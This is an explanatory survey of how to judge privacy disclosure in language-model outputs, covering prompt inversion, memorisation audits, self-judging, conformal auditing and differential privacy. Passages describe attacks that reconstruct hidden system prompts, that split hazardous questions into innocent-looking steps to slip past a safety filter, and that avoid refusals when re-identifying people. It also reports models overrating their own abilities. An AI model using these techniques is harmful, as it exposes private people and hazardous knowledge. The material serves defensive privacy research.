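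Their method divides the average weight change in each direction by its variance across datasets. Suppose a useful skill produces an average change of 5 with a variance of 4, and the trait produces an average change of 1 with a variance of 0.01. The skill scores 5/4 = 1.25 and the trait scores 1/0.01 = 100, although the skill changed the weights far more. They recovered animal preferences by exaggerating the high-scoring direction and seeing what the model started to talk about. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so someone still has to interpret the result. It also requires the base model's weights and several datasets from the same teacher, which a person checking one document won't have.

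Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, generated lists of numbers at random, without a teacher model, so the numbers contained nothing for a judge to find. They calculated which numbers would push a particular model away from naming elephants, and had the training process skip those numbers. The model's stated favourite animal shifted towards elephants. The result is preliminary, but it means that a judge may also need to know which parts of a text someone will train on, and which model they will use.

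### Reconstructing hidden instructions

Companies often give a model instructions that its users can't see, and those instructions may contain private facts. Suppose a hospital's scheduling assistant has a hidden note saying that a doctor was treated for burnout and should get gentler suggestions. The assistant never mentions the note, but it recommends rest in 30% of its answers about her instead of the usual 20%.

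A colleague learns almost nothing from one recommendation of rest. If they thought there was a 1% chance of such a note, they should now think the chance is 1.5%. But if they see 200 independent answers and 60 recommend rest, that result is about 280 times as likely with the note as without it, and the 1% rises to 74%. A judge who approved each of the 200 answers would still have been right about each one individually.

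A trained model can learn many such patterns at once, so a person doesn't have to guess which one to count. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a model on sets of ordinary answers paired with the prompts that produced them. Given a new set of answers, their model writes a likely prompt. It doesn't need trick questions or access to the answering model's internal probabilities. Its reconstructions were often close to the original in meaning, though not word for word, and that would be enough to expose the note about burnout.

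Later work on subliminal learning suggests that even lists of numbers carry some information about a hidden prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measures how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity on average. A student model trained on numbers generated under that instruction acquired a similar shift. Adding the student's shift to a copy of the model without this training made the copy favour the same animal. Instructions whose effects couldn't be imitated by a single shift generally didn't transfer to the student.

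This probably limits what number lists can reveal. Unlike a general preference, a note containing a name, a date and a diagnosis is not easy to express as one shift. However, Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting student did better than any single shift they could find, so the limit isn't absolute.

Judging this risk requires the hidden instructions and a large sample of answers produced with and without them. The company that wrote the instructions can collect both. The model could also help, since it can read the instructions as it writes, but it would have to compare its answer with the answers it would have given without them.

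### Why recalled text looks like composed text

Suppose the summary of the nephrologist's interview says that she rows on Saturday mornings, but the transcript doesn't mention rowing. The model may have invented this detail or recalled it from a local news story in its training data. The sentence would read the same either way, because a model produces both invented and recalled text by predicting one token after another.

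A model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether its output is a common phrase or a memorised personal detail. "Very much" is easy to predict after "thank you" because so many people write it, but a rare personal detail can be just as easy to predict for a model that has memorised it. Memorisation therefore makes the detail look probable when a low probability might otherwise have shown a judge that it was unusual. This effect is strongest in the model that is about to disclose the detail.

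Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021), in *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models*, address this with two kinds of outside evidence. They run a model on its own training data and collect the phrases it predicts correctly. For each phrase, they count the people whose data contain it and measure how unlikely it is under a second model trained only on public text. If the first model gives the phrase about rowing a probability of 60%, the public model gives it 0.01%, and it comes from one person's messages, the first model has probably memorised it.

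Counting how many people wrote a detail matters more than counting how often it appears, because someone who types an address in twenty emails makes it look common even though it belongs to one person. The search used by Inan and colleagues looks for exact wording, so it could miss a reworded version of the detail. They also acknowledge that a model might reveal a detail in response to a prompt unlike anything in its training data, which the search would miss.

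Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, measure the risk while the model is being trained. Each training text pushes the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient, *g*. Their score is

gᵀ S⁻¹ g

where the matrix *S* summarises the gradients of the other texts, plus a small constant λ in every direction. The score is high when a text pushes the weights in a way that few others do.

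Suppose λ is 0.1 and a batch has seven texts. Six say that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and each pushes the same weight by 1. The seventh is the story about the rower, which pushes a different weight by 1. For each of the six, the other five contribute 5 to *S*, so the score is 1/5.1, or about 0.2. No other text pushes the seventh text's weight, so its score is 1/0.1 = 10. A model would learn that Napoleon lost at Waterloo even if any one of the six were removed.

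Abdelghafar and colleagues prove that the sum of these scores over training sets an upper limit on how much the finished model can reveal about whether a text was in its training data. In their experiments, the scores also strongly predicted which passages an attacker could extract. But the score applies to a training text, not to a sentence in an output, and the developer has to calculate it during training. A research group that uses a company's model to summarise interviews has neither the scores nor the training data, so it can't use either method to find out where the rowing came from.

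### Harmless answers that add up

A reader can also piece together a protected fact from individually harmless answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) studies this mainly for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a dangerous substance. The protected fact there is the answer to a technical question instead of a detail about a person, but the difficulty for the judge is the same. Much of this knowledge also has ordinary uses, so a model can't refuse every question about it.

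They measure how much the answers increase an attacker's belief in the correct conclusion. If the attacker gives it a probability of p₀ before reading the answers and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the attacker now thinks the conclusion is. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to conclusions the attacker believes. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

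Suppose an attacker wants to know which of four hospitals the nephrologist works at and considers them equally likely. One answer mentions that her hospital does transplants, which only hospitals A and B do. Another mentions that it is north of the river, which is true only of A and C.

| Answers the attacker has read | Belief in hospital A | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants only | 50% | 0.35 |
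| North of the river only | 50% | 0.35 |
| Both | 100% | 1.39 |

Either answer alone leaves two possible hospitals, but both together leave only one. The joint leakage is twice the sum of the separate figures, so a judge who allowed 0.35 per answer and assumed a total of 0.70 would greatly underestimate it. The second answer leaks more to someone who has already read the first, and for an attacker who starts at 50%, it leaks 0.69.

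Glukhov and colleagues therefore define their limit, ε, by the worst case over all the beliefs an attacker might start with. They prove that *k* answers to questions the attacker chose in advance can leak at most *k*ε plus a term for connections between the answers. In this example, if the attacker may start at either 25% or 50%, ε must be at least 0.69, and two answers can then leak 1.39. The extra term covers cases like Dwork's hint, which reveals little until someone combines it with the release. Differential privacy budgets add up similarly, but they don't depend on the attacker's beliefs.

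The researchers tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model asked a larger model related questions that looked more innocent, then combined the answers. The same filter checked every question and answer. In biology, the average leakage was 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another. An established method that tries to trick the larger model into answering directly scored 0.43 and 0.28. With natural logarithms, an attacker would score 0.95 by going from a 25% guess to about 81% confidence.

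The attacks rarely triggered the filter. In biology, the more successful attacker triggered it 0.34 times per attack on average, and an attack usually involved about six exchanges. The attacks aimed to answer multiple-choice questions, which is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project, and both the models and the filter date from 2024. A newer filter might flag more of the attacker's questions, but it would still have to allow many of them because students and doctors ask them too.

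A judge can calculate this leakage only if it knows what the attacker wants to find out, what they already believe and which answers they have already received. Glukhov and colleagues also show that limiting the total leakage makes a model less useful. One of their defences returns the real answer only some of the time and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose a provider wants ten answers to leak no more than 1.0 in total. If the answers together leak no more than the sum of their individual leaks, each may leak 0.1 on average. Where the worst answer would leak 0.69, the provider can give real answers only about one time in seven, to honest users as well as attackers. The limit also starts again for anyone who opens a second account or asks another company's model.

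## When the judge holds the capability it is judging

A judge can't detect some disclosures from a single output, but most of what exposes the nephrologist is in her summary. It gives her job, rough age, city and country of origin, which a capable reader can combine. The model that wrote the summary is an obvious choice for that reader. But to rate its own text, it has to predict what an attacker could do with it, and its closest evidence is its own ability to do the same.

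A model's verdict on its own output is hard to interpret. It may rate "moved from Ireland to Brisbane" as harmless because nobody could find the nephrologist from it, or only because the model couldn't. If the model doesn't know how few nephrologists work in Brisbane, that could be why it both kept the detail and approved the result. A more capable model would be a better judge, but attackers can often use that model too.

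### The case for letting the author judge

The model that wrote the summary has advantages in judging it. With the transcript, it can identify what the summary must hide and check whether a guess is right, whereas an outsider who arrives at a name usually can't confirm it. The transcript may also show that only one hospital runs the programme she describes, which other readers would have to discover. The model can attack the text immediately and repair it before anyone else sees it. A publisher who uses another company's model has to send that company the text, which is itself a disclosure.

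In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) provide good evidence that this can work. They trained one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to rewrite synthetic comments, infer the writer's attributes from its own rewrites, and judge how much meaning survived. A much stronger model, GLM-5, correctly inferred 62.0% of the same attributes from the original comments and 26.0% from the rewrites. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the comments using Staab and colleagues' attack-and-rewrite loop, GLM-5 correctly inferred 36.5%. The small model's rewrites scored somewhat lower for usefulness than Haiku's (0.815 against 0.880), so part of its privacy advantage may come from heavier editing.

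### Asking about an attack and running one

A developer can ask the model that wrote the output how likely an attack is to succeed, or have the model carry out the attack. Asking takes less compute, but it depends on whether models know what they can do. Research on this goes back at least to 2022, when *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al.) examined whether models' confidence matched their accuracy. More recent results are less encouraging.

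In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models 1,140 programming tasks and asked for the probability of success before each attempt. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models generally weren't better at this (Claude models were an exception). In a second experiment, the models received tasks they could solve about half the time and saw how each attempt turned out. Some became more cautious about accepting tasks, but all of them kept predicting success more than half the time.

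*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a similar pattern in models taking a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the hardest problems, but on the rest, their judgments of difficulty barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring hurt their performance most on problems they had judged easy.

This overconfidence could push a disclosure rating in either direction. A model would overstate the risk if it overrates its ability to identify people, and understate it if it overrates its ability to hide them. A developer might therefore get a more cautious answer by asking "Could you work out who this is?" than "Have you removed everything identifying?", though none of these experiments tested that.

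Another question is whether a model knows anything about itself that other models don't. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 model versions on nine behavioural tests, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked the models to predict the results and measured how closely the predictions tracked actual behaviour in different situations.

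| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Correlation with its actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own prediction, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own prediction, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

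The models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general, though asking about the model itself clearly made the answers more flattering. Without the test questions, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic AI agent's. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

Neither the programming tasks nor the behavioural tests involved disclosure, so these results apply to it only by analogy. But they are a good reason to have the model run the attack and to treat its estimate of its own abilities as rough. The attack should also use the actual text. When Blandfort and Pawar ran models on newly invented scenarios that resembled the tests, the results correlated at only 0.14 with behaviour on the tests themselves. Any self-report is also weaker evidence if the model has a reason to misreport.

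### Why the author's success rate is a minimum

Suppose a publisher gives 100 summaries, without the transcripts, to a new copy of the model that wrote them, and the copy correctly identifies 30 of the subjects. Its success rate is *a* = 0.3. An outside attacker with different tools has a success rate of *b* = 0.4. If the two succeed independently, a subject stays hidden only when both attacks fail, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The risk that at least one succeeds is therefore

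1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58

The publisher has measured only *a*, so it would report a risk of 0.3, about half the true figure. The true risk is at least *a*, because an outsider's failure doesn't undo the author's success, but *a* alone isn't enough to work out how much higher the risk is.

The figure of 0.58 holds only if the two attackers succeed independently. In general, the risk is *a* + *b* minus the share of subjects that both identify.

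| How the successes overlap | Identified by both | Identified by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider finds everyone the author finds | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Half the texts are easy for both, the rest impossible | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Independent | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| No overlap | 0 | 0.70 |

The second row, which assumes success rates of 0.6 and 0.8 on the easy texts, is probably the most realistic, because an unusual career helps every attacker. Wen and Li's interviews with false details added show how often attackers can identify the same subjects. Their 12 attackers together identified 69% of the subjects, compared with 57% for the best attacker alone. If the attackers had succeeded independently, their individual rates imply that together they would have identified 99.5%. Treating them as independent would therefore have greatly exaggerated the risk, and relying on the best one would have understated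 it.

The lower bound applies only to attacks that somebody has run and checked. A model's claim that it could identify 30% of the subjects doesn't establish a lower bound, because the model may be overconfident. The attacking copy must also be limited to information that an outsider could get.

### An ability the model doesn't use

A model may fail to identify someone because nobody prompted it to try hard enough. When Wen and Li raised GPT-5 Mini's reasoning setting from minimal to high, its success rate on their full set of model-written interviews rose from 24.8% to 38.7%. It searched for the subject by name in 0.1% of interviews at the minimal setting and 33.8% at the high setting. A publisher who adds "check that this is anonymous" to the end of a writing prompt may get a level of effort closer to the minimal setting.

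In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026), each model received a secret word and wrote a short story under instructions not to reveal it. The same model, without those instructions, then saw two of these stories and had to say which one went with a given word. No story contained its secret word, but Claude Opus 4.6 matched its own stories correctly 78.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the secret was "lighthouse", for example, it had written about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

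The researchers then told the models to avoid every theme associated with the word, and Opus's score fell to 25.0%. The secret still leaked, because anyone who reversed Opus's answers would have been right 75% of the time. The models had written about themes so far from the word that the avoidance itself revealed it. For "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety.

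When the instructions told the reader to look for conspicuous absences, Opus scored 59.5% on the same kind of stories, and Grok 4 rose from 30.3% to 69.8%. Llama 4 reached only 38.8%. The secrets in this experiment were single words, not facts about people, and stories leave more room for such clues than summaries do. Still, a publisher who used only the standard question could have seen the attack fail and missed a readable clue.

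### Judging with the answer in view

If the transcript is still in the conversation, it is a poor test to ask the model that wrote the text whether a reader could work out where the nephrologist grew up. The model has just read "Ireland", so its success is weak evidence of what an outsider could infer, and its success rate is no longer a lower bound on the risk. Psychologists call the human version of this problem the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what you know when thinking about someone who knows less.

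In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as characters in a game. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a character who knows no Spanish has to tell a companion what they said. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact, which let Zhang subtract lucky guesses. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters used speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The figure was about the same in scenes where the model, asked separately, correctly stated what the character could understand.

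Five of the six closed models rarely made this mistake, so it isn't inevitable. But the mistake depended on details a developer might not think to test. When Zhang rearranged the prompt for scenes where the character couldn't hear the speech, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points.

Telling a model to ignore information can move its answers further from those it would give without that information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. It compared the odds each model gave to "yes" with and without the person's race and gender. For a small Qwen model, the two typically differed by a factor of about 4. Telling Qwen to answer as if it didn't know these details increased the factor to about 235. The same instruction also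 moved GPT-4.1 further from the answers it gave without them.

They then put a version of each case without race and gender into the same conversation and told the models to consider only that version. The answers were still further from the blinded answers than with no instruction. By analogy, it is probably not enough to tell the summary's author to forget the transcript and read the summary as a stranger would.

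None of these role-play and fairness tests involved rating disclosure risk. If the curse of knowledge affects models' disclosure ratings as it affects people's judgments, the author model's ratings will overstate how easy the secret is to guess. That overcaution could lead a publisher to delete harmless details, losing useful content without gaining any protection.

### Clues the author can't see

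Removing the transcript doesn't help when the model that wrote the text lacks the knowledge needed to recognise a clue. In one version of their training, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded a model whenever a copy of it, acting as the attacker, guessed an attribute wrongly. The model learned to keep the revealing clue and reword it just enough to mislead that copy. For example, it might change "Brisbane" to "a warm state capital on a river", and a weak attacker might then guess Perth.

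GLM-5 could often still work out the attributes from these rewrites, getting 43.0% right on the harder comments. It got 37.7% right when the training had instead penalised every confident guess, right or wrong, which pushed the rewriting model to delete the clue. The difference isn't due only to disguise, because the first set of rewrites also kept more of the original meaning. But this experiment did test disclosure on a model's own rewrites, and the rewriting model's attacks had made them look safer than they were.

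Another worry is that a model will go easy on text it recognises as its own. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models recognise and favour their own outputs, and that stronger recognition goes with stronger favouritism. Later work has complicated both findings. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did little better than chance when they had to say which of ten models wrote a text. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) lists earlier studies with different formats and results. In one, models recognised their own text when they had to choose between two candidates, and in another they mostly relied on how good the text seemed.

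Favouritism may not depend on recognition. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models given a false identity favoured the name, company and chief executive that went with it. The paper also notes that a model might simply prefer the style it writes in. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) concludes that models share a preference for model-written text and have no detectable extra preference for their own.

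Fujita and colleagues tested whether judges favour models from their own family when assessing disclosure. The two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, read answers from models in both families without seeing the secret. Sonnet gave Anthropic's models a violation rate 1.14 times the average for all models, while GPT-4o gave them 0.98 times the average. The same results imply that GPT-4o gave OpenAI's models 1.02 times the average and Sonnet gave them 0.92 times. Each judge was therefore slightly harsher on its own family than the other judge was. These results show no sign of leniency towards a judge's own family, but two judges are too few to establish a pattern.

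The secret-word stories allow another comparison, between reading one's own text and reading someone else's:

| Reader | Opus 4.6's stories | Sonnet 4.6's stories | Llama 4's stories | DeepSeek V3.2's stories | GPT-5.4's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote them | 78.1% | 70.5% | 79.3% | 77.6% | 41.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 66.2% | 76.7% | 86.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 64.3% | 77.6% | 50.0% |

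Opus beat DeepSeek by 9 to 12 points regardless of which model wrote the stories, excluding those by GPT-5.4, which no reader could match better than chance. If writing a text gave a model an advantage in reading it, the gap should have narrowed on DeepSeek's own stories, but it hardly did. The reader's strength seems to have mattered more than authorship, so a weak model's trouble judging its own text comes mainly from being a weak reader in general.

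### Refusals that look like failed attacks

Developers often want models to decline to identify people. Declining makes a model safer to offer to the public, but less useful for testing whether a text is safe. On the 143 model-written interviews that Wen and Li used to compare protections, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting identified 95.1% of the subjects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 96.5%. When instructed not to identify anyone, both scored 0%. The interviews were as revealing as before, and a model that gives no name may still have found one during its search.

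A publisher who recorded those refusals as failed attacks would set *a* to zero. That is a valid lower bound, but it does not measure the risk from an attacker who leaves out the instruction. Training a model to refuse could have the same effect on its scores, though Wen and Li tested only an instruction. An attacker may also be able to avoid a refusal by splitting the job into innocent-looking steps, as Wen and Li did in a separate study of real interviews: working out what public records people in a profession usually leave, extracting matching details, and searching for works that fit.

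Refusals and failures therefore need separate counts. Rewording the question may also help. On one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests of harmful behaviour, models almost always denied that they would behave that way, but their answers about AI agents in general partly tracked the actual rates of that behaviour. Similarly, asking how a capable agent might identify the nephrologist could produce clues that "Could you identify her?" doesn't, although that study didn't test questions about disclosure.

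### Better tools and later models

Even a willing, well-prompted model may be weaker than the attacker who eventually reads its text. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), for example, describes seven systems that alter recordings to hide who is speaking. Each system's score is the attacker's error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common, and guessing gives 50%. The organisers' standard attacker had an error rate of at least 40% against all seven. Against the best attacks from an open competition, all seven scores fell into a band that starts at 20%. The ranking also changed, so a publisher who relied on the standard attacker might have chosen the wrong system.

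Language models have quickly become better at identifying people from text. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42.0% of the subjects of the same 143 interviews, less than half as many as GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026). Wen and Li call this a qualitative shift within roughly a year. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model for its time, so the comparison exaggerates the pace of progress. But someone who tested texts with it in 2025 would have cleared many that a later model can trace to their subjects.

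### Separating the author from the judge

The simplest remedy is to have the model judge the finished summary in a new conversation that contains nothing else. In Zhang's role-play scenes, giving models only what the character could observe stopped the leak. Christian and Mazor let models question a new copy of themselves, and found that seeing the blinded copy's answer worked better than any instruction to ignore information. The copies weren't always properly blinded, because the models wrote the questions themselves and sometimes included the information the copy wasn't supposed to see. Even when GPT-4.1 was trying to ignore gender, a third of its questions contained gendered pronouns.

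Disclosure testing can avoid most of that problem, because software can pass on the summary unchanged. The question still has to be open-ended, since "Can you tell that she had treatment for burnout?" gives away the secret. A separate step, with access to the transcript, can then check whether the answer is right. The model that wrote the summary shouldn't be able to overrule the result, as models in Christian and Mazor's experiments sometimes did. This removes the curse of knowledge, but a new copy of the model still has the same blind spots.

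A different model may fill some of those gaps, but only if it is good at the task. If Opus had read DeepSeek's stories in place of DeepSeek, the success rate would have risen by 9 points, but if DeepSeek had read Opus's stories in place of Opus, it would have fallen by 11. Keeping the author's attack and adding another is safer, since a second attack can only raise the lower bound. The publisher knows who the subject is, so wrong guesses cost money but cause no false alarms.

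With several attackers, the useful measure of each is how many people it finds that the others miss. A publisher who can run only two should choose a pair with different strengths, such as one that has memorized a great deal and one that searches well, even if a third has a better average. The combined count is still a lower bound on how many people could be found, because attackers the publisher didn't try might find more.

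The remaining remedy is to repeat the test as models improve. A publisher could run last year's approved summaries through this year's models and count how many approvals it would reverse. That count would show how much margin to leave in future releases. The publisher could also take down the summaries that failed, but it couldn't recall copies readers had already saved.

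## Calibrating a model's estimates against known cases

A research group that has summarised earlier interviews knows who each summary is about. It can use those summaries to learn how an attacker's scores behave, and then draw a statistical conclusion about a new summary. The scores can be inaccurate, as long as they are inaccurate in the same way on old and new summaries.

Huang and colleagues built Conformal Privacy Auditing on this idea. The method uses an attacker's ranking of candidates to produce an ambiguity set, a list of candidates that contains the true person with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

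### From a ranking to an ambiguity set

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect texts along with the name of each text's subject.
2. Run the attacker on each text, so that it gives every candidate on a fixed list a probability. If the attacker is a model that only returns names, ask it many times and count its answers.
3. Score each text by adding up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to and including the true person.
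4. Sort the scores and choose a cutoff.
5. For a new text, run the same attacker and calculate the same running total for each candidate. The ambiguity set is everyone whose total is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the attacker gives five candidates probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. If the true person comes third, the text's score is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.85.

With *n* known texts and an acceptable miss rate of α, the cutoff is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 texts and 90% coverage, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If a new text resembles those 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90 and the set includes the true person.

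This works even for an overconfident attacker. If it always assigns 99% probability to its first choice but the true person often comes second or third, most of the scores will be above 0.99. The cutoff will also be above 0.99, so the sets will include the second and third choices.

The scoring rule produces an empty set when the attacker gives one candidate an unusually high probability. With a cutoff of 0.85, for example, an attacker that gives one candidate 95% produces an empty set, because even that candidate's total is too high. A publisher should therefore treat an empty set like a set of one.

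### How large the sets were

Huang and colleagues tested the method on human-written texts, not on model outputs. The table shows results for a 95% coverage target.

| Texts and attacker | Candidates | First guess right | Median set | Sets containing the true person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court records, profiles with metadata only | 1,268 | 5.2% | 1,268 | 92.9% |
| Court records, profiles with keywords | 1,268 | 97.3% | 1 | 97.3% |
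| Same, searching with clues picked out by a language model | 1,268 | 71.5% | 20 | 97.0% |
| Wikipedia-style biographies | 1,000 | 36.2% | 264 | 95.6% |
| Anonymised descriptions of fictional characters | about 400 | 50.0% | 169.5 | 97.0% |

On the court records, replacing metadata with keywords reduced the median set size from all candidates to one. Coverage stayed close to the target throughout, so the statistical part of the method works.

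It is much less clear that a publisher can use set size to decide what to release. Huang and colleagues suggest withholding or further redacting a text if its set has fewer than a minimum number of candidates, and mention Ontario's 9% threshold as an example of such a rule. A publisher might turn 9% into a minimum of 12 candidates, since one in 12 is 8.3%. The typical description of a fictional character has about 170 candidates and would pass easily, yet the attacker's first guess was right for half of these descriptions.

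Both figures can be correct because the set has to be large enough to include subjects the attacker ranks low. If half the subjects are ranked first and some are ranked 150th, a 95% set must extend far down the ranking, and the same cutoff applies to the easy texts. Huang and colleagues warn that one divided by the size of the set isn't a probability of re-identification.

The sets may not separate risky texts from safe ones. In another test on the biographies, Huang and colleagues scored each text by the true person's rank alone. Every set then had the same size, 179, so a rule requiring a minimum set size would release all the texts or none. Like a judge that assigns a 10% risk to every text, such a method is calibrated but can't rank texts by risk.

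### What the guarantee covers

The 90% guarantee is an average over texts. Suppose 90% of a group's summaries describe general practitioners and 10% describe specialists. If the sets contain the true person for 95% of the general practitioners and 45% of the specialists, the overall figure is 90% and the guarantee holds, even though sets for specialists like the nephrologist omit the true person 55% of the time.

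The long-run coverage of a 90% cutoff also depends on which known texts the group collected. With 99 texts, it typically varies by about three percentage points from one collection to another. The guarantee applies to all new texts before any selection, so if the group publishes only those with large sets, the published texts may have a different coverage rate.

A change in the attacker also breaks the guarantee. Huang and colleagues tested an attacker that compared each blog post with profiles made from other posts by the same authors. With ten posts in each profile, 94.0% of the candidate sets contained the true author. When they cut the profiles to one post but kept the old cutoff, coverage fell to 83.5%. The median set size stayed at 176, so it did not reveal the drop. Recalculating the cutoff for the shorter profiles restored coverage to 94.6% and raised the median to 222.

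In that test the attacker became weaker, and the old cutoff made the posts look riskier than they were. An attacker that improves is a greater concern for a publisher. It would rank more true authors near the top, so coverage would probably rise, and a publisher who checked only for low coverage would miss the change.

Editing the texts can cause the same problem. Huang and colleagues set a cutoff on one version of the court records and applied it to a more heavily redacted version, and coverage fell from 96.5% to 92.3%. A publisher who redacts a text because it failed the audit therefore can't rely on the old cutoff when auditing it again.

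### Why a large set doesn't show that a text is safe

The guarantee is only that the set probably contains the true person, so a list of everybody would satisfy it. A small set from a properly calibrated attack is good evidence of disclosure risk, but a large one shows only that this attacker couldn't narrow the list further.

For example, on the court records in the table, an attacker that searched with clues from a language model was left with a median of 20 candidates, while plain word matching on the same documents and profiles left one. The number of candidates also depends on the attacker's effort. On anonymised descriptions of famous people, asking a Llama model for clues ten times instead of once cut the median from 120 candidates to 78.

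Requiring a higher confidence level also makes a text look safer, because the set of candidates grows. For the more heavily redacted court records, the median set contained one candidate at 90% confidence, four at 95% and 19 at 99%. A publisher that requires at least 12 candidates would release the typical record at 99% and withhold it at 95%, even though the text and the attacker are the same. Publishers therefore have to specify the confidence level in the release rule before they see the results.

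The candidate list can matter as much as the attacker. Suppose an attacker reads the nephrologist's summary with a public register of Brisbane's 80 kidney specialists, which gives only names and hospitals. First names suggest which doctors are women, but the attacker can't use the register to narrow the list by age or country of origin, so the ambiguity set has 32 people. A former colleague has a list of eight women she has worked with and knows roughly how old they are and where they trained, so her set has one person. Both sets can be valid at 90% for their own attacker, but the summary meets the minimum of 12 people only with the register.

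A third list might be a year-old register that omits the nephrologist because she has just moved from Ireland. No set drawn from that list can contain her. Huang and colleagues measured this effect by keeping only the attacker's 50 best matches for each description of a fictional character. The true subject was missing from 16% of these shortened lists, and coverage fell to 84%. The sets were also smaller, since none could exceed 50.

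An ambiguity set also concerns identity disclosure only, so even a large one gives no protection if everyone in it shares the protected fact.

### Text that needs no judging

Differential privacy avoids these questions by restricting how a program produces its text, so nobody has to inspect the outputs for leaks. It can't strongly protect an accurate summary of one interview, but a differentially private program can learn from hundreds of interviews and write similar artificial ones or describe their common themes.

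Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPSVec*, describe a current method for writing artificial texts. To imitate a private collection of film reviews, it works like this:

1. A model that has not seen the private reviews writes a pool of generic ones.
2. A program matches each private review to the most similar generic one, counts the matches and adds noise to the counts. The two generic reviews with the highest noisy counts become examples for the model to follow.
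3. The model writes a comparison set of artificial reviews from those examples.
4. The program feeds private and artificial reviews through the model in pairs and records the difference in the model's internal activity. It shortens any difference above a fixed length, averages them and adds noise.
5. The program adds this average difference to the model's activity at every step while the model writes new reviews.

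With 500 private reviews and a maximum length of 5.5, replacing one review can shift the average by at most 2 × 5.5 / 500 = 0.022, which determines how much noise step 4 needs. Nothing after step 4 uses the private reviews, so the model can write any number of new reviews without using more of the privacy budget.

In the main tests, ε was 5 or 3. At ε = 3, ignoring δ, a reader who starts out 1% sure of something about one review can become at most 17% sure. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a score called MAUVE to measure how closely the artificial reviews resembled real ones. The artificial reviews scored 67.8, compared with 89.3 for other real reviews. A classifier trained on the artificial reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 90.7% when trained on real reviews. The gap in MAUVE scores was wider for reviews of scientific papers,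 where artificial reviews scored 33.0 and real ones 95.8.

The private reviews mostly made the artificial ones sound more authentic and barely helped with the classification task. When the model wrote film reviews without private data, the classifier still reached 83.2%, though the MAUVE score was only 19.2. A research group should compare results with and without private data before it accepts any privacy risk.

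Other methods apply the privacy guarantee to each word as the model writes, so longer texts use more of the privacy budget. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) greatly reduces the computation this requires. When the method used seven real hospital discharge summaries to generate each artificial one at ε = 10, its output had a MAUVE score of 72.0, compared with 68.6 for text the same small model generated without any private summaries.

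### Describing what people have in common

For a group that wants to publish findings, themes may be more useful than artificial interviews. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a private alternative to Clio, the Anthropic system whose model auditor failed to detect major leaks in a simulated attack. Urania groups similar conversations, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and software adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the published description receives only the most common keywords.

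The noise limits how much one conversation can affect the keywords, and this limit holds whatever the writing model does with them. The descriptions are less detailed as a result, because the model can only guess at anything that isn't in the keywords.

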